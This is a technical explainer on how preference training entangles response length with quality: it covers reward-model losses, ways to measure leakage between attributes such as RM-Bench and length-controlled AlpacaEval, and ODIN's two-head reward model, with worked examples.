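# Training reward models and language models to keep preference dimensions apart

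## Why does preference training mix length with quality?

Preference training adjusts a language model towards responses that people, or AI models standing in for them, judge to be better. It usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and fine-tuning on example conversations. The judgement is often only a choice between two responses, but each response has many properties that a person could rate or measure separately, such as correctness, formality and length. Researchers call these properties attributes, and preference training tends to change several of them together. In the best-documented case, a model trained to be helpful also becomes long-winded. Entanglement is a link inside a model through which changing one attribute also changes another, and leakage is the unrequested change that results.

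### From comparisons to a trained model

The classic form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads a prompt $x$ and two responses, then marks one as chosen ($y_w$) and the other as rejected ($y_l$). Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, whose job is to score responses. In the usual design, which *ODIN* (2024) describes before proposing a change to it, the reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one new linear layer on top. This layer, the reward head, turns the network's internal features for the whole response into a single number $r(x,y)$. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons:

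$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so $\sigma$ of the score difference is the predicted probability that the rater prefers $y_w$. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. The loss falls as the chosen response's lead grows, by the same amount whether the lead comes from better content or from more words.

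The reward model then scores responses from the language model in training, the policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets how hard training resists the move. The ideal solution has a simple form: each response keeps its original probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$, with a rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Optimisation therefore reweights responses that the starting model could already have written.

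Best-of-n selection does something similar without changing the model. The developer draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Fine-tuning on the kept responses makes the gain permanent. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The trained policy can also act as an implicit reward model (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*).

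### Ratings of separate attributes

A choice between two responses doesn't show why the annotator made it, so some research groups collect a rating for each attribute instead. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 annotators in the United States rate some 37,000 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Length is a count of tokens, words or characters, while verbosity is how wordy a response is for its prompt. If the prompt is a yes-or-no question, "yes" alone is succinct, but a "yes" that also restates the question and explains the answer is verbose. Under the guidelines, two responses of equal length can deserve different verbosity ratings if their prompts differ.

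For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and sampled four responses to each from a pool of 17 models. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored the four responses side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not on verbosity. A group that wants both UltraFeedback's scale and a verbosity score has to take the verbosity score from HelpSteer, as Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) did in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*.

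Ratings make it possible to train a regression reward model, which has one output per attribute and learns by minimising the squared distance between its predicted ratings and the raters' own. Its scores also mean the same thing from prompt to prompt. Bradley–Terry scores do not, because adding any function of the prompt alone to them leaves the loss unchanged. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a successor dataset, also claims that a model that has to predict verbosity explicitly can tell it apart from overall quality. Whether the model does so depends on why verbosity and quality are entangled.

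### Where the link comes from

The mixing begins in the preference labels, which tend to favor longer responses. The test set in *ODIN* comes from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, and in 66% of its pairs the chosen response is the longer one. A rule that always picked the longer response would therefore be right 66% of the time, while the ordinary reward model in the same study was right 70.1% of the time. A model could get most of that accuracy from length alone, though the small gap doesn't prove that this one did. OpenAssistant isn't unusual in this respect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, describes longer responses as systematically over-represented among chosen ones.

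Part of this correlation is legitimate, since a longer answer often has room for more of the relevant facts. Length bias is only the preference for longer responses beyond what their content justifies. A choice between two responses does not show how much of the preference came from content and how much from length bias.

Attribute ratings give a closer look. The table shows how strongly each attribute correlated with the helpfulness rating in the two NVIDIA datasets.

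| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Response length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The correlation between helpfulness and verbosity almost vanished within a year. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that verbosity influenced their annotators less. That may be right, but the responses also came from stronger and more varied models and were three times as long on average, and each had at least three annotators where HelpSteer had one. The figures cannot show which change caused the drop, but they do show that the correlation depends on the dataset. Dimensions other than length can also be entangled. Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94, so a model sees few examples from which it could learn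 to tell them apart.

Raters can also create links between dimensions. Someone who likes a response overall may rate it higher on every dimension, a tendency psychologists call the halo effect. Language models that act as raters show something like it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that when language models classified business models, adding an irrelevant line saying that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed the business shifted the results by 12 to 13 percentage points.

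The evidence is thinner for ratings of chatbot responses. In one case in *JudgeProfile* (2026), 21 language-model judges compared two responses, and 15 preferred the same one. Twenty rated that response as more detailed, and 19 rated it higher on each of depth, verbosity, politeness and formality. Overall, the judges' ratings leaned toward it on 72 of 87 attributes. This could be a halo effect, or the response could have had more of all those qualities, and a single case isn't enough to tell which. Seven people also judged the pair. All seven found that response warmer, but four of them preferred the other overall, so people can at least sometimes credit a response on one attribute without letting that decide their other judgments.

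Consistent bias in raters is a bigger problem than random error because more data will not average it out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes in theory how a systematic shift in raters' judgements passes into the learned reward and then into the policy. The paper leaves open how large the effect is in real systems.

Even with clean ratings, a regression reward model of the HelpSteer kind computes every output as a weighted sum of the same internal features. The verbosity output needs features that carry information about length, and the helpfulness output can use them too. Minimising squared error will make it do so wherever length helps to predict the helpfulness rating. Explicit verbosity prediction therefore lets the model represent length separately, but nothing in the loss keeps length out of the helpfulness output. ODIN's two-headed reward model is an attempt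 to add that constraint.

### How optimisation enlarges it

All of this might amount to a slight tilt in the scores. Training then pushes on the tilt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly how far. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any bounded property $g$ of a response, and length under a token limit is one. Under the ideal KL-penalised policy $\pi^*$, the average of $g$ changes by

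$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\lambda}\big)$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ under the starting model. When optimisation is light, the right-hand side is close to $\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)/\lambda$. In words, responses get longer if, among those the starting model already writes, the longer ones tend to earn more reward. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for best-of-n, in which a power of the response's rank takes the place of the exponential. Optimisation on this account amplifies a tilt and cannot create one. A starting model whose responses all had the same length would not lengthen at all, however biased the reward.

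A worked example makes the size of the effect concrete. Suppose that, across a model's responses to a prompt, quality $Q$ and length $L$ follow a joint normal distribution, each with variance 1, and correlate at 0.5. Then

$$L = 0.5\,Q + \text{a remainder independent of } Q$$

Responses that are one standard deviation better than average in quality are also half a standard deviation longer on average, so selecting them also favors length, though nobody asked for it. Best-of-4 selection has nearly this effect, because the best of four draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The kept response is therefore about 0.51 standard deviations longer on average.

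Even with a perfect reward, which scores only quality, KL-penalised training lengthens responses by 0.5 standard deviations for every one it gains in quality, because the two are correlated. If the reward model has a length bias, so that $r = Q + 0.5L$, the covariance with the reward is 1.25 for quality and 1.0 for length. Training then lengthens responses by 0.8 standard deviations for every one it gains in quality, and the extra 0.3 comes from the reward model's error.

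In real training runs, responses can grow much longer than seems necessary for quality. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that grades each response against others to the same prompt. Average response length on a chat benchmark doubled, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified version of the training achieved comparable or better benchmark gains at 1,178 tokens, so most of the extra text was not needed for the improvement.

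DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) observes that these updates push the policy towards verbosity if the chosen responses are systematically longer.

Reward models are not always biased towards longer answers, however. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics questions with answers of varying wordiness. A model built on DeBERTa, a small language model from 2020, favoured wordy answers, but state-of-the-art reward models could overcorrect and penalise them. The covariance argument also applies with the sign reversed, so a policy trained against a reward model that penalises wordiness would become terser.

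### Two aims

Researchers who try to undo the link are after one of two things. Some want length out of the reward altogether. Huang and colleagues state this aim in its plainest form, writing the reward as a sum

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

of an underlying reward $r^*$ and a bias $b$ that depends only on the response's length $|y|$; the task is then to estimate $b$ and subtract it. Others want to keep length and hand it to the user as a control. In *Arithmetic Control*, Wang and colleagues argue that one score can only fit an average user, while many people want answers that are helpful and also short. Their policy therefore takes a preference direction, a set of weights on helpfulness and verbosity, along with the prompt. The model in *HelpSteer* offered a simpler dial: when Wang and colleagues raised the verbosity rating they requested, the mean response grew from 422 to 1,125 characters.

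A length control should change length a great deal on request without changing quality. For a reward model, *One Bias After Another* sets a different target: scores may vary with length overall, but not when correctness stays the same. In the worked example, that means removing the 0.3 standard deviations of length growth caused by the reward model's error and accepting the 0.5 that came with quality. A developer who allows no growth has to reject some of the better responses, because better responses are longer on average. *Reward Bias Substitution* likewise warns that, in practice, uniform pressure against length can remove informative content along with the padding.

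## How is leakage between attributes measured?

Leakage appears in a reward model as a link between the scores and an attribute that should not affect them, and in a policy it appears in the generated text. Researchers measure the two differently, and most of these measures can be zero even when leakage remains.

### Correlation with length

The usual first check on a reward model is the correlation between its scores $r$ and the lengths $L$ of the responses. *ODIN* reports three versions. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

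$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, L)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)\,\mathrm{sd}(L)}$$

Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks instead of raw values, so it also registers a curved relationship, as long as the curve keeps rising or keeps falling. Kendall's coefficient counts pairs of responses. A pair is concordant if the longer response has the higher score and discordant if it has the lower one. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ responses,

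$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

All three coefficients range from −1 to 1, but a zero on all three doesn't establish independence. Suppose five responses have 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens and score 1, 3, 4, 3 and 1. All three coefficients are zero because the rise and fall cancel, but length completely determines the score, and best-of-n selection would pick the 300-token response every time. Real reward models can also have a nonlinear relationship between length and score. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 measurement in which scores rose with length up to roughly 100 tokens and then flattened. A correlation computed mostly on long responses could be near zero and miss the dependence among short ones.

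Pooling responses from different prompts can also hide a relationship between length and score. Suppose two prompts have two responses each. For the first prompt, a 100-token response scores 2 and a 300-token response scores 4. For the second, a 300-token response scores 0 and a 500-token response scores 2. Within each prompt, the longer response scores 2 points higher, but over all four responses the three coefficients are again exactly zero. The policy selects among responses to a given prompt, so the relationship within prompts is the one that affects training.

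The pooled correlation is also partly arbitrary, because Bradley–Terry scores aren't comparable between prompts. Adding 2 points to both scores for the second prompt changes no preference but moves the pooled Pearson correlation from 0 to 0.71. Computing the correlation within each prompt and then averaging avoids this, but requires several responses per prompt. ODIN's training penalty instead uses a correlation over a batch that mixes prompts.

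*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, reports a similar case in real data. Across 1,200 responses, the Spearman correlation between length and judged sycophancy was 0.178, but it was 0.548 and 0.510 within two of the seven prompt categories and −0.163 within another. The pooled correlation therefore describes none of these three categories well. The audit used judges' sycophancy ratings rather than rewards, and the groups were categories rather than single prompts.

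Zero may not be the right target for the correlation between reward and length, even when the correlation is computed correctly. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are uncorrelated with length, since people often favour detailed answers. In the first section's worked example, the quality-only reward $Q$ has a correlation of 0.5 with length $L$, and the biased reward $Q + 0.5L$ has a correlation of 0.76. For the correlation to be zero, the reward has to be $Q - 0.5L$, which ranks the shorter of two equally good responses higher.

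*One Bias After Another* found Spearman correlations of 0.27 and 0.30 on RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, for two Skywork models that it describes as trained to have no length bias. A third model, from the Allen Institute for AI, had a correlation of 0.37. These correlations alone don't show how much of each is due to bias.

### Accuracy on pairs

Preference pairs avoid the pooling problem because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Researchers compute the reward model's accuracy separately on the pairs in which people chose the longer response and the pairs in which they chose the shorter one. ODIN's ordinary reward model was right on 86.8% of the first group but only 39.3% of the second, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Its overall accuracy of 70.1% does not show this gap.

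Label noise can produce some of this gap even when the model has no length bias. Suppose the longer response is better in two-thirds of pairs, and annotators mislabel one pair in five at random. A model that always identifies the better response would then agree with the labels on 89% of the pairs where they favour the longer response and on 67% of the others, a gap of 22 points. The labels that favour the shorter response contain proportionally more mistakes because fewer of them are correct to begin with. ODIN's baseline had a gap of 47.5 points, more than noise of this size would explain.

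Writing the pairs to order removes this difficulty. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, started from a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt, mostly from the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. For chat prompts they induced factual errors and had people check them, and for code and mathematics they used unit tests and known answers. GPT-4o then produced three versions of each response: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three groups:

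- In the easy group, the correct response is the more detailed or more formatted one.
- In the normal group, both responses have the same style.
- In the hard group, the incorrect response has the richer style.

In one example of the problem, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

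The strongest model in the 2024 tests, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right on 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. These scores are out of date, but the pattern shows how to read the benchmark. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a model that relies on content should do well on all three groups, while one that relies on length or formatting should do well on the easy group and badly on the hard one. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct showed the reverse pattern, scoring 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, which suggests that it favours concise answers.

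A test made only of hard pairs can mislead, because a reward model that always ranked the shorter, plainer response higher would get a perfect score. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses only the hard group from RM-Bench and adds Arena-StyleConflict, a set of human votes in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted response. These votes are closer to real use than GPT-4o's rewrites, but they are selected in the same one-sided way. Results on such sets need to be compared with results on an easy or matched group.

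RM-Bench doesn't isolate length perfectly either. Its concise versions are summaries, so they lose content as well as words. In the chat section, they average about 40 tokens, compared with 351 for the detailed correct versions. Liu and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between reward models' accuracy on the hard and normal groups and the later performance of policies trained with those models. This is higher than the original RewardBench's 0.21, but it remains uncertain whether RM-Bench predicts how trained policies will perform.

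The same pairs can test a reward model with several outputs. Liu and colleagues plotted the correctness and verbosity scores from NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a regression reward model of the HelpSteer kind. On safety prompts, correct responses had higher correctness scores at every length, as they should, but on mathematics and code the correct and incorrect responses overlapped heavily. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model struggled to separate correctness from other factors. The overlap is weak evidence of that, because a model that could not spot the errors would produce it too. Leakage would appear as correctness scores that change with length when the facts stay the same.

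### Comparing policies at equal length

For a policy, the obvious measurement is average length before and after training. By itself it can't tell useful detail from padding, and quality scores have their own weakness, because the language models that usually provide them tend to favour long answers. ODIN deals with both by plotting the two against each other. GPT-4 compares the policy's responses to 300 prompts with those of the starting model, and the win score is

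$$50 + 100 \times \frac{n_{\text{win}} - n_{\text{lose}}}{n}$$

so 50 means parity. Each training run gives one or more points, with average length on one axis and win score on the other. The points that no other point beats on both axes form the Pareto front. A method is better if its front is higher, meaning a better score at the same length.

This largely cancels the judge's bias toward longer responses, but it requires many training runs. The front also keeps only the best points, so a method with more runs has more chances of a lucky one. And two policies with the same average length can differ greatly if one always writes responses of moderate length and the other alternates between terse and rambling ones.

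Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, adjust the score instead. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model $m$ with a baseline $b$ on 805 instructions. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\frac{L_m - L_b}{\mathrm{sd}(L_m - L_b)} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

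The $\theta$ terms are the general quality of the two models. $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and the $\psi$ terms are how strongly each model responds to that difficulty. The middle term is the effect of length, and tanh makes it level off when the difference in length is large. Setting that term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate if both models had written equally long responses.

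Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Across these prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard responses ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its adjusted rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the p-value for the improvement was 0.07. The adjustment can be gamed. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's outputs to a few characters and kept the ones that did well, the win rate rose from 3.7% before adjustment to 25.9% after it. Constraining the length coefficient reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

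The adjusted rate shows leakage only when read alongside the length figures. By design, it should hardly move if training doubled the length of a policy's answers with padding and changed nothing else. The regression also doesn't separate the reasons the judge preferred longer answers, so it may remove credit for useful detail along with credit for padding.

### Every behaviour against every other

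Both of these methods follow two attributes. Extending them is simple in principle. Researchers can score the model on a longer list of attributes before and after a change, using the same prompts, and subtract the scores. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without training, by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations as it writes. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses this approach to measure how steering affects language quality, general capabilities and safety. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measure how steering each of 67 behaviours affects all the others.

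For each source behaviour $i$, they vary the steering strength and have another language model rate the responses from 1 to 4 on every target behaviour $j$. On each prompt $p$ they fit a straight line of rating against strength, with slope $\hat{\beta}_{ijp}$. One entry of the cross-effect matrix is the average slope over $P$ prompts:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} \hat{\beta}_{ijp}$$

The matrix used 96 prompts and three open-weight models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, with about 128,000 generations per model. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a statistically significant effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points across the usable range of steering. Random directions moved the ratings by about 0.007.

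Unlike a correlation, the matrix measures the effect in each direction separately. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. A symmetric measure cannot represent these differences, and similarity between the steering directions explained at most 23% of the effects.

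A single pattern, elaboration versus terseness, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Response length explained at most 19% of the effects, so this pattern is more than the familiar link between quality and length. Counting only tokens would have missed most of the side effects, including changes in initiative and depth of explanation.

The matrix depends heavily on the judge. A second language model used as judge agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of fifteen headline behaviours. Averaging over prompts can also cancel effects that run in opposite directions on different prompts, much as pooling does for correlations. The published numbers describe the effects of steering. A matrix for preference training would need separate training runs for each attribute, which would take far more compute.

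### Movement against a request

A cross-effect matrix records how far each behaviour moves, but not how far a user wanted it to move. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, build the request into the measure. They place every text at a point whose coordinates are its attributes, each scaled from 0 to 1. The source text is at $z_0$, the user's target at $z^*$ and the model's output at $\hat{z}$. Steering error is the distance between target and output, $\lVert z^* - \hat{z} \rVert$. To separate its causes, write $d = z^* - z_0$ for the requested move and split the error $z^* - \hat{z}$ into a part $e_{\parallel}$ along $d$ and a part $e_{\perp}$ at right angles to it. Then

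$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert e_{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert e_{\perp} \rVert}{\lVert \hat{z} - z_0 \rVert}$$

Miscalibration is how far the model overshoots or undershoots the requested movement, as a fraction of that movement. The orthogonality score is the share of the model's actual movement that lies off the requested direction, so 0 is best.

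Suppose the coordinates are length and formality, and a user wants a text at (0.5, 0.5) moved to (0.2, 0.5). The model returns a text at (0.3, 0.7). Length has changed by −0.2 instead of the requested −0.3, and formality has changed by 0.2 instead of zero. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.224$. Miscalibration is $0.1/0.3 = 0.333$, because the cut in length is a third smaller than requested. The model's total movement is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.283$, so orthogonality is $0.2/0.283 = 0.707$.

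The orthogonality score is the sine of the angle between the requested and the actual move, here 45 degrees. A text that moves in exactly the opposite direction therefore scores a perfect 0, and the mistake shows up only in miscalibration. A tiny stray movement can score 1, the worst possible score. Returning the source unchanged also keeps the score low, and on one two-attribute test, Llama3.1-8B copied the source word for word in 135 of 1,024 cases. When Chang and colleagues later trained that model by reinforcement learning, they used the full steering error as the main training signal.

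The benchmark for untrained models has 64 source texts, taken from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television synopses, with 32 goals for each text, or 2,048 goals in all. Formulas measure the four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, diversity of vocabulary and length in words. Each goal specifies changes in three of them. The goals are spread evenly over the possible combinations of changes, so rare requests such as "more formal but shorter" count as much as common ones.

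Llama3.3-70B had a median orthogonality of 0.718, the best (lowest) in the Llama 3 family. Movement in a random direction in four dimensions would have a median of about 0.91. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of movement, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. However, they were hardly better at avoiding off-target movement. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models showed the same pattern.

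The median orthogonality score of 0.718 reflects both unrequested changes and wrong proportions among the three attributes requested in each goal. For example, if a user asks for equal increases in length and formality and the model changes only length, the score is 0.707 even though no unrequested attribute has changed. The median doesn't show how much each kind of error contributes.

Comparing two kinds of request gives cleaner evidence of entanglement. Harder texts tend to be more formal, so a request to raise both difficulty and formality follows the usual correlation, while a request to raise one and lower the other goes against it. Llama3.3-70B had a steering error of 0.404 on the correlated requests and 0.535 on the anti-correlated ones. Chang and colleagues also checked whether the correlations came only from the source texts. After they accounted for source and instruction, many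 of the correlations changed sign, which suggests that the model contributes to them.

The newest models in the benchmark are GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen3, all from 2025. No one appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models, so the results may well understate how well current systems perform.

### Avoidable leakage and real trade-offs

Some off-target change comes with the requested change, and removing it means giving something up. The worked example with quality and length shows where the line falls. Suppose a developer lets the policy move a fixed distance from the starting model, a KL divergence of 0.5, and considers three different rewards. The ideal policy for each shifts average quality and length by these amounts, in standard deviations:

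| Reward | Gain in quality | Growth in length |
|---|---|---|
| $Q - 0.5L$ (uncorrelated with length) | 0.87 | 0 |
| $Q$ (quality only) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| $Q + 0.5L$ (biased towards length) | 0.94 | 0.76 |

A policy at this distance can gain at most 1.00 in quality, or 0.87 if the developer wants no growth in length. If shorter is better at equal quality, both outcomes lie on the Pareto front, and the choice between them depends on what users want. The biased reward produces longer and worse responses than the quality-only reward, so its outcome lies off the front. A policy at the same distance could have gained the same 0.94 in quality with only 0.19 of extra length, so the other 0.57 of length added under the biased reward is avoidable leakage.

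Nobody knows the true front for real models, because experiments find only the points that some method has reached, and a later method may do better. A single better response proves that leakage was avoidable, but little can be concluded from a failed search. Chang and colleagues found such responses by drawing four from Llama3.1-8B and keeping the one with the lowest steering error. Median orthogonality fell to 0.673, below that of the much larger Llama3.3-70B with a single response, so at least some of the off-target movement was unnecessary.

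Leakage is easier to show with the attributes Chang and colleagues use than with length and quality. The formula for reading difficulty uses sentence length and syllables per word, and the one for formality uses parts of speech, so a writer can in principle adjust either alone. However, Chang and colleagues note that a trade-off between miscalibration and orthogonality can be ruled out only if the attributes are independent. Length and helpfulness are not independent, so the practical test for them is whether another method reaches the same quality with less text, as the modified training in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* did.

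## How do two reward heads separate length from quality?

An ordinary reward model produces a single score, so any effect length has on that score carries into the policy's training. *ODIN*, by researchers at the University of Maryland and NVIDIA, splits the score between two heads. One head captures the annotators' preference for longer responses, and the developer removes it before reinforcement learning starts. The other head is meant to score quality alone.

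### Splitting the score

An ordinary reward head multiplies the reward model's vector of internal features, $h(x,y)$, by one row of weights. ODIN has two rows over the same features, $W_Q$ for quality and $W_L$ for length:

$$r^Q(x,y) = W_Q\,h(x,y), \qquad r^L(x,y) = W_L\,h(x,y)$$

Only the final layer grows, so the second head adds almost no computation. The preference pairs train the sum of the two scores through the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

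$$\mathcal{L}^R = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_w) + r^L(x,y_w) - r^Q(x,y_l) - r^L(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

This loss cannot tell the heads apart. The sum is $(W_Q + W_L)\,h(x,y)$, which a single head could produce, and shifting weight from one row to the other leaves it unchanged. A second loss therefore assigns length to one of them:

$$\mathcal{L}^L = \big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

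Here $\rho$ is Pearson's correlation and $L$ is the number of tokens in the response. The first term falls as the quality score becomes less correlated with length, whether positively or negatively. The second falls as the length score becomes more positively correlated with length. Their lowest possible sum is −1, reached when $r^L$ is an exact linear function of length and the quality score is uncorrelated with length, and therefore with $r^L$. The length head then works much like a control variable in a regression. It accounts for a fixed advantage per extra token, leaving the quality head to account for the rest of the annotators' choices.

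The first section's worked example shows what this division does at its best. Quality $Q$ and length $L$ correlate at 0.5, and suppose that annotators' choices follow $Q + 0.5L$, where $0.5L$ is length bias. If the length score is proportional to $L$ and the quality score is uncorrelated with $L$, the sum can split in only one way:

$$Q + 0.5L = (Q - 0.5L) + L$$

The length head absorbs both the length bias and the legitimate link between length and quality, leaving $Q - 0.5L$ in the quality head. ODIN therefore trains toward a policy that does not lengthen its responses at all. In the earlier comparison at a fixed distance from the starting model, the quality head's reward gained 0.87 standard deviations of quality, compared with 1.00 for a quality-only reward.

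In practice the constraint is looser. ODIN estimates the correlations on batches of 128 pairs. In samples that small, even a score with no true correlation with length would show an average absolute correlation of about 0.07, so the loss never settles at exactly −1. ODIN also applies the length loss to chosen and rejected responses separately. Chosen responses tend to be longer and score higher than rejected ones, and the loss doesn't penalize this difference between the groups. In the worked example, if choices follow $Q + 0.5L$ without error, requiring zero correlation within each group gives a quality score of $Q - L/3$, which still has a correlation of 0.19 with length over all responses.

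The third loss acts on the weights themselves and pushes the two rows towards a right angle:

$$\mathcal{L}^O = \big|W_Q W_L^\top\big|$$

These extra losses have a degenerate solution. If every weight in $W_Q$ is zero, the quality head gives every response the same score, so its scores have no correlation with length, and $W_Q W_L^\top$ is also zero. The length head could then do all the ranking, and deleting it would leave only the quality head's identical scores. ODIN prevents this with weight normalisation, a technique from 2016 that writes each row as a size times a direction, $W = g\,V/\lVert V\rVert$. The row cannot vanish as long as $g$ stays away from zero.

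The complete training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^R + \lambda_L\,\mathcal{L}^L(x,y_w) + \lambda_L\,\mathcal{L}^L(x,y_l) + \lambda_O\,\mathcal{L}^O$$

ODIN sets both $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_O$ to 1 and reports that this worked without much tuning. After training, reinforcement learning uses only $r^Q$.

### Orthogonal weights can give correlated scores

It is easy to assume that orthogonal weights are what separate the two scores. They do not do it on their own. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, the covariance of the scores is

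$$\mathrm{Cov}(r^Q, r^L) = W_Q\,\Sigma\,W_L^\top$$

and $\Sigma$ does not appear in the orthogonality loss. Take a network with just two features, each with variance 1, that correlate at 0.6. The weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perfectly orthogonal, so $\mathcal{L}^O$ is zero. The scores are simply the two features, though, and they correlate at 0.6:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = 0.6$$

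Uncorrelated scores need different weights here. With $W_L = (0,1)$, choosing $W_Q = (1,-0.6)$ gives a covariance of $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$, and the angle between the two rows is about 121 degrees. Orthogonal weights guarantee uncorrelated scores only in special cases, such as when the features are uncorrelated and all have the same variance.

The angle between the rows also depends on the coordinates the network uses for its features. Multiplying the features by an invertible matrix and the weights by its inverse can change the angle but leaves every score the same. Unless one head is a multiple of the other, some such matrix will make the two orthogonal, so a small orthogonality loss is no evidence about the scores.

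*ODIN* makes a subtler case for the orthogonality loss. Because the features are also trainable, the network can learn to place length information along $W_L$ and quality information along $W_Q$, and orthogonal rows then keep the two in separate subspaces. That is possible, but the length loss is what pushes the network to arrange the features this way. The orthogonality loss may also have had little effect, because a model of the size ODIN used has 4,096 features at the last layer, and two random directions in a space that large are already almost at right angles, with a typical dot product of about 0.01.

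### The correlation almost disappears

The researchers built both the reward model and the policy from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters based on Meta's Llama 2. The preference data came from the English part of OpenAssistant, where a prompt with $k$ ranked responses yields $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. That gave 22,065 training examples for the reward models. They trained an ordinary reward model and ODIN for three passes over this data, tried three learning rates for each, and kept the versions with the highest validation accuracy.

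| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN, length loss only | ODIN, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with length | 0.451 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.422 | −0.04 | 0.008 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.338 | −0.05 | 0.006 |
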